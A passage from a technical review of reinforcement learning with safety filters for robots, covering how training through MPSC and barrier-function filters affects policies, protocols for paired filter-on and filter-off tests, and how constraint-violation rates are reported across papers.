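Ending episodes early also changes what the policy learns. Hamilton and colleagues ended pendulum episodes at the first violation, and they added 5 to the reward at every step to make most rewards positive. Otherwise the policy might have learned to end the episode as fast as possible. The same could happen with safe-control-gym's default quadratic cost, since that reward is never positive and a quick crash avoids further negative rewards.

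The remaining 0.22% violation rate is roughly one violating step in every two episodes. The group attributes it to the softened state constraints, which let the solver return plans that slightly exceed a limit. Logging the slack variables could confirm this. If a violation follows a step on which the filter needed no slack, softening cannot be the cause, and the model error probably exceeded the assumed bound.

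Filtering made each training step about five times slower (11.6 ms against 2.3 ms). However, the runs with action filtering and safe resets reached 80% of their final return in about a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. At these speeds, the filtered runs would reach the 80% mark in half the computing time but take twice as long to reach 200. On a real robot, where every step takes a fixed time and a crash is expensive, the number of steps matters more than computing time. The best filtered setting had a smaller advantage over the fastest-learning violation penalty, passing 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps.

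The group also tried two established safe learning methods, the safety layer and constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected total constraint cost. Neither converged on these tasks.

### The Crazyflie trials

For the hardware trials, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies in a more detailed simulation of the Crazyflie and then flew them on the real drone, with five flights per setting. The training violations below therefore happened in simulation. For the real flights, they report the return and how fast the inputs changed, but no violation count.

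| Training | Training steps with a violation | Return in flight (maximum 375) | Input rate of change in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 47.7% ± 14.6 | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 ± 15.9 |
| Standard, $\beta = 1$ | 14.3% ± 12.8 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 ± 5.0 |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 11.9% ± 10.9 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 ± 13.0 |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 1$ | 6.3% ± 7.5 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 ± 6.0 |
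| Filtered, $\alpha = 10$ | 2.7% ± 3.0 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 ± 8.7 |

Filtering no longer brought training violations close to zero. The simulation randomly varied the drone's physical properties and added noise to its motion and observations. The filter used a simple linear model, so its predictions were often wrong. The average violation rate now fell as $\alpha$ rose, probably because a more cautious policy leaves more room for the filter's mistakes. However, the spreads are wide, and the difference between $\alpha = 0.1$ and a plain violation penalty is much smaller than either spread.

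The paper's headline gains over standard training without a penalty, up to 20% more return and up to 35% less input change, come from different policies. The policy with $\alpha = 1$ had the 20% gain in return but reduced input change by only 16%. Compared with the policy trained with a violation penalty, its return was 1.4% higher, but its inputs changed 39% faster. On this simpler task, training with a violation penalty did nearly as well as training with the filter, at least for flights with the filter on. Training with the penalty was also slightly faster, at 14.2 ms per step instead of 16.4 ms.

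### Does a filter limit the best possible performance?

A filter rules out some actions, so it might seem that a policy trained through one must end up worse. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen if the filter is permissive enough. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the system safe forever, and let $\mathbb{U}_{\text{safe}}(\mathbf{x})$ contain the actions that are certain to keep it there. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies two conditions everywhere in $\Omega^*$:

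$$\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{u}) \in \mathbb{U}_{\text{safe}}(\mathbf{x}) \;\text{ for every } \mathbf{u}, \qquad \phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} \;\text{ for every } \mathbf{u} \in \mathbb{U}_{\text{safe}}(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first condition ensures that any policy run through the filter executes only safe actions, so its expected return can't exceed that of the best safe policy. The second ensures that the filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the filtered system can achieve the same return. The two optima are therefore equal. The theorem also guarantees that if a policy's expected return in the filtered system is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, it is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, provided the policy runs through the same filter.

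The proof assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, reward and filter do not change over time. In a tracking task, the reward depends on a moving reference, so the state has to include the position along the path to satisfy the last assumption. A multi-step MPSC filter breaks that assumption during training because it simulates the policy and so changes whenever the policy does. The one-step filter that the Toronto group used for training avoids this problem.

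The theorem's assumption of a perfect filter is the hardest to meet. MPSC tightens its constraints and requires a plan that reaches the terminal set in time. A CBF with a low decay rate brakes early. Both may therefore reject safe actions. If a short horizon caps the climbing speed at 1 m/s, training cannot produce a filtered policy that climbs faster. The theorem does not quantify this loss.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with approximate filters and five seeds. The car had to reach a goal among obstacles in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a walled square in the other. One filter simulated a learned fallback policy until the car stopped, and training with it produced no violations. Its final returns matched or exceeded those of two methods without a filter. This supports the claim, but a car is an easy case because it is safe once it stops. A quadrotor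 has no such simple fallback. In the Toronto simulations, the best filtered training had a 1.8% higher return than training with the best violation penalty when both policies ran with the filter on, but this difference was well within the variation between runs.

All of this concerns the filtered system, where action aliasing means a policy can be optimal and still propose full thrust under the ceiling every time. Some recent methods allow this. *FAITH* (2026) trains through a filter without any safety term in the task reward, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. That is reasonable if the filter always stays on, but such a policy may do badly in a filter-off run even when training went as planned.

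### What to record before a filter-off test

A filter-off result is hard to interpret without the training settings. The penalty weight $\alpha$ is easy to omit, but *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that weights combining task and safety losses depend on the problem and are sensitive to how the optimisation proceeds. Papers should report the action units with the weight, because an action range ten times as wide makes the same $\alpha$ a hundred times as strong.

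| Setting to record | How it can affect the filter-off run |
|---|---|
| Filter type in training, with its horizon or decay rate and any slack penalty | The policy may have learned to rely on this filter, or to stay inside limits that only this filter imposes |
| Penalty: on corrections or violations, constant or squared, its weight and the action units | Without a penalty on corrections, training through a filter gives little reason to propose safe actions |
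| Action stored for learning | Storing the certified action can distort PPO's updates |
| Reset rule | A policy that always started in certifiable states has little practice in recovering from others |
| Early stopping, and the sign of the reward | The policy may never have flown beyond a limit, or may have learned to end episodes quickly |

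## Running the same policy with the filter on and off

*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review article by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues in the Toronto group, reports an early paired run of a PPO policy stabilising the cart-pole with and without an MPSC filter. The policy violated the limits without the filter, which is unsurprising because the review calls it sub-optimal. With the filter, the cart-pole stayed within its limits. The filter intervened early in the run, mostly when the system was about to cross a limit or leave the set of states from which the filter could still correct it.

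Brunke and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and they plot trajectories and inputs but give no violation counts. As in every paired test, the two runs are in different states once the filter has made its first correction, so the policy receives different inputs from then on. A filter-on run therefore records what the policy proposes in states that the filter allows, and a filter-off run is needed to show where the policy's own actions lead.

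### A protocol for the paired test

The aim is to make the filter the only difference between the two runs.

1. **Freeze the policy.** Stop all learning and save the network weights. If the training code rescales observations with a running average, freeze that too, or the policy will keep changing during the test. Use the mean action instead of a random sample, because PPO's exploration noise can cause violations by itself.
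2. **Fix the starting states.** Draw them once, save them and use them for every policy.
3. **Fix the disturbances.** Draw the noise for each episode in advance and replay it step by step, along with any randomised masses or lengths. Setting the same seed may not be enough. If some component draws one extra random number when the filter is on, all later noise in that run will differ.
4. **Run every episode twice.** In the filter-off run, let the filter compute its certified action but send the policy's own action to the simulator. This gives a record of the corrections the filter would have made.
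5. **Log every step.** Save the true state, the observation, the uncertified and certified actions, the action the simulator received, the constraint values, the slack and the solver's status.

Step 4 needs some care with MPSC because some versions fall back on the last valid plan when the solver fails, but in a filter-off run the system has not followed that plan. The code should mark that time step as a failed solve instead of logging a correction based on the old plan.

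Comparing the two runs' logs is a simple way to check the set-up. Both runs apply the same actions under the same disturbances until the filter first corrects an action, so their states should match up to that point, apart from solver error. If the states diverge earlier, something other than the filter differs between the runs.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose returns vary between starting states with a standard deviation of 14 in both conditions, and the correlation between the two runs from the same start is 0.9. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of

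$$14\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 6.3,$$

compared with 19.8 if the two conditions used unrelated starts. With 100 starts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.63 instead of 1.98, so a gap of 2 points would stand out in the paired test but not in the unpaired one. More starting states can't replace more training seeds, however. A hundred flights of one policy measure that policy precisely and say little about what the same training would produce next time.

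### Four combinations of training and evaluation

Testing policies trained with and without the filter gives four cells:

| | Evaluated with the filter on | Evaluated with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the filter** | How well the filter works with a policy that has never met it | What ordinary training achieves by itself |
| **Trained with the filter** | How the complete system performs in the conditions it trained for | Whether the policy still behaves safely alone, or depends on the filter |

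Comparing cells across a row shows what the filter does to a given policy, and comparing them down a column shows what training with the filter changed. Hamilton and colleagues filled all four cells in their ablation study, which they proposed as a better standard for comparing safe learning methods.

Leaving out one combination of training and evaluation settings can make a result impossible to attribute. Suppose a paper reports that policies succeed 99% of the time when trained and evaluated with a filter, and 50% of the time when trained and evaluated without one. The whole gain might come from using the filter during evaluation, which would make it unnecessary during training. Checking this requires evaluating policies trained without the filter while the filter is on.

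Penalties usually change along with the filter. If only the filtered training penalises unsafe behaviour, a difference within a column of the table may come from the penalty rather than the filter. The unfiltered row should therefore include at least one policy trained with a penalty.

### The quadrotor evaluation

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reported results for all four cells for the 3D quadrotor. They used the MPSC filter to find 100 starting states from which a safe plan existed, then tested every policy from those states. With five training seeds per setting, each condition had 500 flights.

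With the filter on, no policy violated a constraint, whether it was a standard policy trained without any of the filter-based changes or one trained with all of them, so the violation count can't rank them. The filtered runs had violated constraints on about 0.22% of training steps. At that rate, the 125,000 evaluation steps of one setting would have included about 275 violations. The evaluation used a two-step filter instead of the one-step filter from training, and probably no exploration noise, which may explain the difference.

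With the filter off, all of the approaches violated the constraints, though less often with a higher penalty on violations or corrections. The paper plots these counts without tabulating them, but it does tabulate the returns, out of a maximum of 250:

| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| Standard | $\beta = 0.01$ | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 |
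| Standard | $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| Standard | $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

These returns leave out the training penalties, so they measure only how closely the drone followed the path.

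Every standard policy did better without the filter. Turning it on reduced performance by 21.9 points for the policy without a penalty but by only 7.7 for the policy with $\beta = 1$, presumably because a more cautious policy conflicts with the filter less often.

The filtered policies with small penalty weights perform very well with the filter on and very poorly without it. A drone that tracked as well as it did with the filter on would earn a return of 11.2 in about 13 steps, or a quarter of a second. The reward is close to zero once the drone is 2 m from its reference, so most of these flights must have gone badly wrong almost immediately. The starting states don't explain the failures, because a safe plan existed from each of them and the filtered policies had also begun their training episodes in states that the filter could certify.

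At $\alpha = 10$ the two averages are identical, but the spread of ±50.0 with the filter off suggests that the policy still needed the filter. If that spread is a standard deviation over flights, some flights must have scored far below average, since none can score above 250. For example, the average and spread would match if about one flight in 18 lost the drone and scored 11 points, while the others averaged 222 and varied as much as they did with the filter on. A single bad training seed could also produce these numbers, if one of the five policies averaged about 115 and the other four about 235. Results for each seed would show whether all five policies are at risk of occasionally losing the drone or only one performs badly.

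At $\alpha = 100$, the spread is much smaller and the average again hardly changes, but the return with the filter on is 11.7 points below that of the best setting.

Policies can still differ in filter-on runs on measures other than violations. The norm of the input's rate of change, which indicates chattering, was 16.4 ± 17.0 for standard training without a penalty and 3.0 ± 3.1 for filtered training with $\alpha = 100$. Standard training with $\beta = 1$ gave 3.2 ± 3.0, so smooth flight under the filter does not require training with it.

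### Why a policy violates constraints without the filter

A filter-off violation can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

**The policy proposes unsafe actions in familiar states.** Action aliasing during filtered training can cause this. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, saw a severe case when they used soft actor-critic (SAC), which adjusts the policy towards actions its critic rates highly, to train simulated robots to reach goals among obstacles. The critic overrated unsafe proposals because the filter had always kept them from causing harm. Without the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The suite's usual policies are trained with PPO, which doesn't search for the action with the highest critic value, so this figure may not apply to them.

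**The policy reaches states that were absent from its training.** After filtered training, these include near-collisions. A small error or a gust may take the unfiltered system into one, and the policy's next action may make matters worse. Gadipudi and colleagues address this problem separately from the overrated proposals. They address the overrated proposals by training policies only on the safe actions that the simulator executed. For near-collisions, they generate artificial examples, use the filter to compute a safe action in each, and train the policy to imitate it.

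The figure-eight task rewards violations because its reference path leaves the limits. More training near the limits wouldn't change this, so the designer has to move the path or penalize violations.

The quadrotor returns narrow down the causes. With the filter off, the standard policies violated constraints and tracked the path better, as one would expect if the task rewards violations. Such rewards can't be the main reason the filtered policies with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ violated constraints, because flying away from the path earned them almost nothing. These policies must have proposed unsafe actions in familiar states, drifted into unfamiliar states, or both. The action logs are needed to tell which.

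#### Reading the logged corrections

In a filter-on run, the filter keeps the system largely in states like those of filtered training. If it often makes large corrections there, the policy is proposing unsafe actions in familiar states. If the corrections are rare and small but the filter-off run still fails, unfamiliar states are the more likely cause. In that case, the corrections logged during the filter-off run should start small and grow as the system moves away from the states seen in training.

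If the task rewards violations, the filter's corrections should cluster where the reference path crosses a limit, at the same points on every lap. Plotting the corrections against position along the path shows whether they do.

A correction log also contains actions that the filter rejected unnecessarily because of a short horizon or a low decay rate. The filter-off run helps to identify them. If the simulator applied an action that the filter would have corrected, and no violation followed within about a second, the correction may have been unnecessary. A later action by the policy may also have prevented the violation, so one such step is weak evidence, but a large share of them suggests that the filter is too cautious. A one-step MPSC filter makes these cases easier to identify than a multi-step one, which also changes safe actions to avoid abrupt corrections later.

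With a CBF filter, there is a more direct measure. Gadipudi and colleagues calculate by how much the policy's own action breaks the barrier condition. In the notation used here, this residual is

$$\nu = \max\big(0,\; -\gamma h - \dot{h}\big),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change under the uncertified action. It is zero when the action satisfies the condition, and it requires no optimisation. For robots whose input is their velocity, and for barriers based on distances to obstacles and walls, they prove that at each time step of length $\Delta t$

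$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \gamma \Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t.$$

If $h$ is below zero, each step removes a fraction $\gamma\Delta t$ of the shortfall and adds at most $\Delta t\,\nu_t$. A policy that starts in the safe set and never has a residual above $\bar\nu$ therefore keeps $h \ge -\bar\nu/\gamma$ however long it runs. With a decay rate $\gamma$ of 2 per second and a largest residual $\bar\nu$ of 0.1 m/s, the system can go at most 5 cm past the barrier. If the designer placed the barrier more than 5 cm in front of the obstacle, there is no collision.

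The bound applies only if the residual stays small in the states the unfiltered policy visits. Measuring it in filter-on runs would miss the unfamiliar states that cause problems. The suite's robots also respond to forces or thrusts instead of velocity commands, so the proof does not cover them directly. The residual is still worth logging.

#### Removing the filter for short stretches

Turning the filter off for a few steps during a filter-on run can help separate the policy's unsafe proposals from the effects of drift into unfamiliar states. Each filter-off period starts in a state that the filter has kept safe, and its short length leaves the policy little time to drift.

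Suppose a 1D quadrotor is climbing at 1 m/s, 10 cm below its ceiling, and can brake at 5 m/s², which gives it exactly enough room to stop. If the policy proposes +2 m/s² and the filter is off for one step at 50 Hz, the drone overshoots the ceiling by 2.9 cm even if it brakes fully from the next step on. If the policy instead brakes at 4.5 m/s² during that step, the overshoot is only 2 mm. Turning the filter off very briefly can therefore show how bad the policy's proposals are in familiar states.

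Drift produces a different pattern. A policy might act safely in familiar states but have a 0.2% chance at each step of entering a state from which it can't recover. With the filter off for 5 steps, it would fail about 1% of the time, and with the filter off for a whole 250-step episode, about 39% of the time. Testing many filter-off gaps of 1, 5, 25 and 125 steps at random points in the episode, and plotting the failure rate against gap length, would show which pattern a policy follows.

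The violation count has to continue after the filter comes back on. In the ceiling example, a two-step gap in filtering at +2 m/s² ends with the drone almost 6 cm below the ceiling, but the drone can no longer stop in time and overshoots by nearly 6 cm. A script that counts violations only during the gap would record none, and one that attributes every later violation to the filter would record a filter failure.

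| Likely cause | Corrections in the filter-on run | Short gaps | Return with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals in familiar states | Frequent and large near the limits | Violations follow even one-step gaps | Often much lower |
| Unfamiliar states | Rare or small | Mostly harmless, with more failures as gaps get longer | Lower, with a wide spread between flights |
| The task rewards violation | Clustered where the reference leaves the limits | Violations follow gaps at those places | As high or higher |

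A policy can fit more than one row. The standard quadrotor policies, for instance, were trained without the filter and with a reward that favoured crossing the limits. Changing one thing at a time helps separate the causes. If the filter-off violations disappear after the user moves the reference path well inside the limits and retrains the policy, the task was the cause.

### Should the filter come off at all?

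Researchers disagree about how much a filter-off result matters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues care about the performance of the certified system and assume that the filter will stay on. They accept that a policy may come to depend on it. They treat the collapse without the filter as a reason never to remove it, even after training with a correction penalty, because removing it also removes the safety guarantee and may lower performance.

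Other work goes further and designs the policy around the filter. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* always run with the filter used in training. This filter searches for a nearby certified action and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The task policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues also concerns a policy together with its filter, so a poor filter-off result would not contradict it.

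The opposing case begins with the computing time and state information a filter needs. In *CBF-RL*, Yang and co-authors filter in simulation and aim to deploy the policy alone, because they argue that humanoid robots have little computing time to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state. These demands can grow quickly for teams of robots. Gadipudi and colleagues report that a joint filter for 20 robots takes 16.9 ms per step, a third of the control period, and needs every robot's state and proposed action. Their filter-free policy takes 0.6 ms per robot and uses only what that robot can sense. Both problems are smaller for a single quadrotor with a CBF filter.

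#### The CBF-RL ablation

Yang and co-authors tested their approach on a point robot that had to cross a two-dimensional world with randomly placed obstacles. They trained four variants: with a CBF filter and a safety reward, with only the reward, with only the filter, and with neither. Part of the safety reward is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the correction and $\sigma = 0.5$. It is zero without a correction and approaches −1 for large ones, so unlike the squared penalty in the quadrotor study, it hardly distinguishes a large correction from a very large one. The table gives the share of 1,000 random tests in which the robot reached its goal. The last two columns repeat the experiment with random noise added to the robot's velocity.

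| Training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter on, noisy | Filter off, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 96.7% | 36.8% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% | not tested | 87.6% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% | not tested | 55.0% |

The policy trained with only the filter performed worst when the filter was off, even worse than the policy trained with no safety measures. With the filter on, it nearly matched the best policy. This agrees with the quadrotor results at low penalty weights, although the robot, filter and task were all different.

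The safety reward accounts for most of the success with the filter off. Without noise, adding the filter during training raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. With noise, the gain was 4.1 percentage points, about three standard errors, but the table doesn't report variation between training seeds, which Hamilton and colleagues found to be large. The stronger argument for using the filter in training here is that it prevented violations during training and sped up convergence.

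Yang and co-authors conclude that their policy performs well with or without the filter. It does, but removing the filter raised failed tests from 10 to 73 in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is. Four cells of the table are empty because nobody tested the filter on policies trained without it. The 99.0% in the first row therefore can't show that training with the filter improves the filtered system, since adding the filter only at test time might have brought the reward-only policy to the same level.

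#### Does filter-free safety carry over to harder tasks?

Gadipudi and colleagues retested the CBF-RL method without a filter in their own simulations, with 300 episodes per setting. A single robot collided in 0% to 4% of episodes. With three robots, the collision rate ranged from 3.3% to 67.3%, and it was highest when the robots controlled their acceleration instead of their velocity and had four obstacles to avoid. CBF-RL was designed for a single robot, and Gadipudi and colleagues developed a competing method, so the retest is not a fair measure of CBF-RL at its best. It still shows that a good filter-off result in an easy setting is weak evidence that a method will be safe in a harder one.

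One of the lower rates reflects the policies' failure at the task. In a setting with three velocity-controlled robots, four obstacles and local sensing, the retested policies collided in only 4.7% of episodes, but none of the robots reached its goal. Violation counts alone would have made these policies look fairly good.

The method that Gadipudi and colleagues propose had no collisions in 1,800 filter-free episodes when the robots used local sensing, and at least 93% of the robots reached their goals in every setting. The versions that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. Their theory also bounds the probability of a collision without a filter, but the bound is much weaker than a filter's guarantee. For velocity-controlled robots, the probability of a collision with a given obstacle at a given step is at most

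$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\gamma\rho)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the safety margin around the obstacle, $\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]$ is the average squared residual over the training states, and $C$ limits how much more often the deployed policy visits any region than training sampled it. With $C = 5$, a typical residual of 1 cm/s, a decay rate of 2 per second and a margin of 5 cm, the bound is 5% per step. Over an episode of 250 steps, that guarantees practically nothing, even if the policy in fact never collides.

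The filter-off test is useful even if the filter is meant to stay on, because a solver can miss its deadline, a sensor can fail, or the model error can exceed its bound, and the robot may then have to rely on the policy for a few steps. In the quadrotor table, $\alpha = 1$ gives the highest return with the filter on, but $\alpha = 10$ is only 3.4 points lower, well within the spread. With the filter off, $\alpha = 1$ returns 31.2 and $\alpha = 10$ returns 210.7. For a drone whose filter might occasionally drop out, $\alpha = 10$ looks like the better choice, but its filter-off returns vary widely, so it should first be tested with filter gaps as long as the expected dropouts.

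## Reporting violations and comparing them across papers

A paired test produces a long log of constraint values and actions, but a paper has space to report only a few numbers from it. Papers differ in which numbers they report, so two papers could give violation figures of 0.4% and 100% for the same flights and both be correct.

### Measures that can disagree

Papers often call the share of steps with a violation the violation rate. The share of episodes is the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. A total count adds up the violations over a run, so it grows with the length of the run. The worst excess is the largest positive value of the constraint function, in that constraint's units. A paper can also report corrections, either how many actions the filter changed or by how much.

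Suppose two policies each fly 100 episodes of 250 steps. Policy A exceeds a position limit by 2 cm for one step in every episode. Policy B flies 98 episodes without a violation, but in the other two it leaves the allowed region on the first step, never returns and ends up 3 m away.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating steps | 100 | 500 |
| Share of steps | 0.4% | 2% |
| Share of episodes | 100% | 2% |
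| Worst excess | 2 cm | 3 m |

A's share of steps in violation is a fifth of B's, but its share of episodes with a violation is fifty times B's. The more useful measure depends on what the limit represents. If the limit is a wall and contact breaks a rotor, A breaks one on every flight. If it only marks the edge of a camera's view, a single step outside does little harm, and the share of steps is the better guide.

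Papers should report the worst excess as a maximum, because an average can hide it. Averaged over all 100 episodes, B's worst excess is only 6 cm. Averaging may have had a similar effect in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, which tested a barrier filter on safe-control-gym's 2D quadrotor. The lowest barrier value per episode, averaged over three seeds, was between 0.24 and 0.36, which looks safe, but the reported violation rate (the share of steps with a negative barrier) was 0.4%. Both figures can be correct if the barrier went negative in only a few episodes.

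Corrections are ambiguous too. One correction of 10 N and a hundred corrections of 1 N have the same sum of squares. Few corrections can also mean that the filter has stopped working. In the same study, a filter meant to enforce a simulated walking robot's speed limit corrected only 6.2% of steps with one setting. The robot broke the limit on 84.5% of steps, because the motors couldn't satisfy the filter's condition and slack let the filter bypass it. With another setting, the filter overrode 85% of steps and the violation rate was 6.7%. According to the study, that rate is misleadingly low because the robot had hardly learned to walk.

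### Early termination

If the simulation ends each episode at its first violation, policy B's two bad episodes last one step each. The log then contains 2 violations in 24,502 steps, so B's share of steps in violation falls from 2% to about 0.008%. If A's violation comes halfway through the episode on average, its share rises to 0.8%, or 100 violations in about 12,500 steps. By this measure, A goes from five times better than B to about 100 times worse, although neither policy has changed.

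Ending an episode at the first violation also reduces the largest recorded excess. A drone that crosses a limit at 2 m/s can be at most 4 cm past it at the next 50 Hz check, so B's 3 m excursion is never logged. The share of episodes with a violation stays the same, because stopping after the first violation doesn't change whether one occurred. A paper whose episodes end early should therefore report this share, preferably with the time to the first violation.

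When episodes end at the first violation, the total number of violations mostly measures how long the agent lasts per episode. Training usually runs for a fixed number of steps, so an agent that fails quickly starts more episodes. In 100,000 steps, an agent that lasts 10 steps per episode collects 10,000 violations, and one that lasts 100 steps collects 1,000.

In safe-control-gym, the choice of reward can introduce early termination. For the traditional cart-pole reward of one point per upright step, Yuan and colleagues end the episode once the pole passes a threshold angle. This threshold may differ from the angle constraint, so an episode can contain a stretch of violations before ending early.

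### What zero violations supports

A run without violations is compatible with a policy that sometimes fails. Let $p$ be the probability of a violation in one episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 is $(1-p)^{100}$. This chance drops to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%,$$

so 100 clean episodes give a 95% upper bound of about 3% per episode. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of episodes. It is 9.5% for 30 episodes and 0.6% for 500, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

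The rule doesn't work for individual steps, because steps within an episode are far from independent. Once policy B is outside its box, for example, it stays there. The rule would give a bound of 0.012% per step for the 25,000 steps in a hundred clean episodes. But if 3% of episodes went like B's bad ones, 3% of all steps would be violations, which is 250 times that bound.

Small differences between methods need the same caution. Suppose one filter has no failed episodes in 100 and another has two. If the filters were equally likely to fail, both failures would still come from the same filter about half the time.

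The bound also applies only to the policies and starting conditions in the test. For example, the Toronto group's 500 filter-on quadrotor flights per setting had no violations, but they came from only five trained policies. The sample size is therefore five when estimating whether the next training run would also produce a policy with no violations under the filter. Five such policies out of five leave an upper bound of 45% on the probability that it would not.

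The recursive feasibility proof for MPSC also covers policies and starting states that nobody tested, but only if its assumptions hold. A violation count doesn't depend on those assumptions, but it applies only to the conditions tested.

In Oh and colleagues' simulated car experiment, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop, and that comes with a guarantee, kept training free of violations. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, reduced violations compared with the two unfiltered baselines but did not eliminate them. Oh and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in that estimate.

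A filter can also record zero violations where no safety proof applies. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter without giving it a model and saw no violations in any cart-pole test, with 100 episodes per condition. They also derive a safety certificate, but it assumes linear dynamics and a solver that has converged, and their simulated cart-pole is nonlinear. The evidence for safety there is therefore the zero count, which gives a statistical upper bound of about 3% on the violation rate in each condition.

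Probabilistic guarantees can be weaker than they sound. The Koopman filter's safety margin covers 95% of its learned model's prediction errors in a calibration set. Even if later flights resemble that set, the error may exceed the margin on one step in 20. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* calculates that a guarantee over a whole episode of 1,000 steps with two barriers would need roughly 100,000 calibration samples, and that its 2,000 are too few for any such guarantee.

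### The suite's own comparison from 2021

In 2021, Yuan and colleagues compared four methods on cart-pole stabilisation by plotting the fraction of time each spent violating constraints against the amount of training data. One of the four, GP-MPC, is a model predictive controller that uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the nominal model's error and how uncertain that estimate is. GP-MPC tightens its constraints where the uncertainty is high. It chooses the action itself, with no separate policy proposing one, so it isn't a safety filter.

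| Method | Prior model of the cart-pole | What enforces the constraints at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | None | Nothing |
| PPO with safety layer | None, but a pre-training phase learns the constraints | A learned projection of each action |
| GP-MPC | Yes, with overestimated parameters | The controller's own plan |
| Learned CBF | Yes, with overestimated parameters | A safety filter |

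To reduce violations, GP-MPC and the learned CBF needed far less data than PPO with the safety layer. By the end of training, all three spent a similar fraction of time in violation. Plain PPO also improved but didn't match GP-MPC or the CBF.

The figure compares complete systems, so PPO's last place shouldn't be read as a ranking of learning algorithms. Plain PPO is the only entry with nothing to enforce the constraints at test time, so its curve is effectively a filter-off result, while the CBF curve is a filter-on result. The figure can't show whether the CBF's underlying controller, which the text doesn't name, would have been any safer than PPO without the filter. Two more curves would have helped: that controller with the filter off, and the trained PPO policy with the CBF filter on.

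The difference in data needs a similar qualification. GP-MPC and the CBF started with equations of motion that had the right form but the wrong parameters. Elsewhere in the paper, Yuan and colleagues compare tracking and stabilisation error, and they attribute GP-MPC's advantage in data efficiency largely to its prior model. The same explanation probably applies to the violations. A fair count of the safety layer's data would also include its pre-training phase.

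The fraction of time spent outside the limits was still a good measure, because a total count would have favoured GP-MPC, which ran at a lower control frequency, at least in the paper's robustness tests. One second outside the limits counts as 10 violations for a controller that acts 10 times a second, but as 50 for one that acts 50 times a second.

### How later papers count

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) is an older example of counting violations during training. Its predictive filter plans with an ensemble of five neural networks, and a plan is valid only if it satisfies the constraints according to every network. The paper reports the total number of violations during training, averaged over five seeds, on its own simulated tasks, which include a cart-pole and a drone. Every task ends the episode when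 a state constraint fails, so the total is in effect the number of failed episodes.

Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20%, cut their total violations by about a factor of ten, and to zero on the pendulum task. But the totals depend on whether violations in the initial data are counted. Two of the competing methods learned from initial data that deliberately contained violations, which would have been as harmful on a real robot as any others.

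Yin and colleagues count during testing instead. For each condition they run 100 episodes of 300 steps and report the share of violating steps, together with the sum of squared corrections. A conventional controller proposes the actions, and random noise with an average of up to 8 pushes them towards the limits (the force limit is 10). These are their results for the tracking task with an average push of 5:

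| Filter | Share of steps in violation | Sum of squared corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.31% | – |
| Model-based predictive filter | 68.08% | 693 |
| Learned filter, ordinary neural network | 0.00% | 1,220 |
| Learned filter, their method | 0.00% | 189 |

The two learned filters had equal violations and differed only in their corrections. The model-based filter nearly tripled the violations compared with the unfiltered run, an increase readers could not have seen if the paper had left out the unfiltered row. This may be partly because the filter predicted with linearised equations while the simulation was nonlinear.

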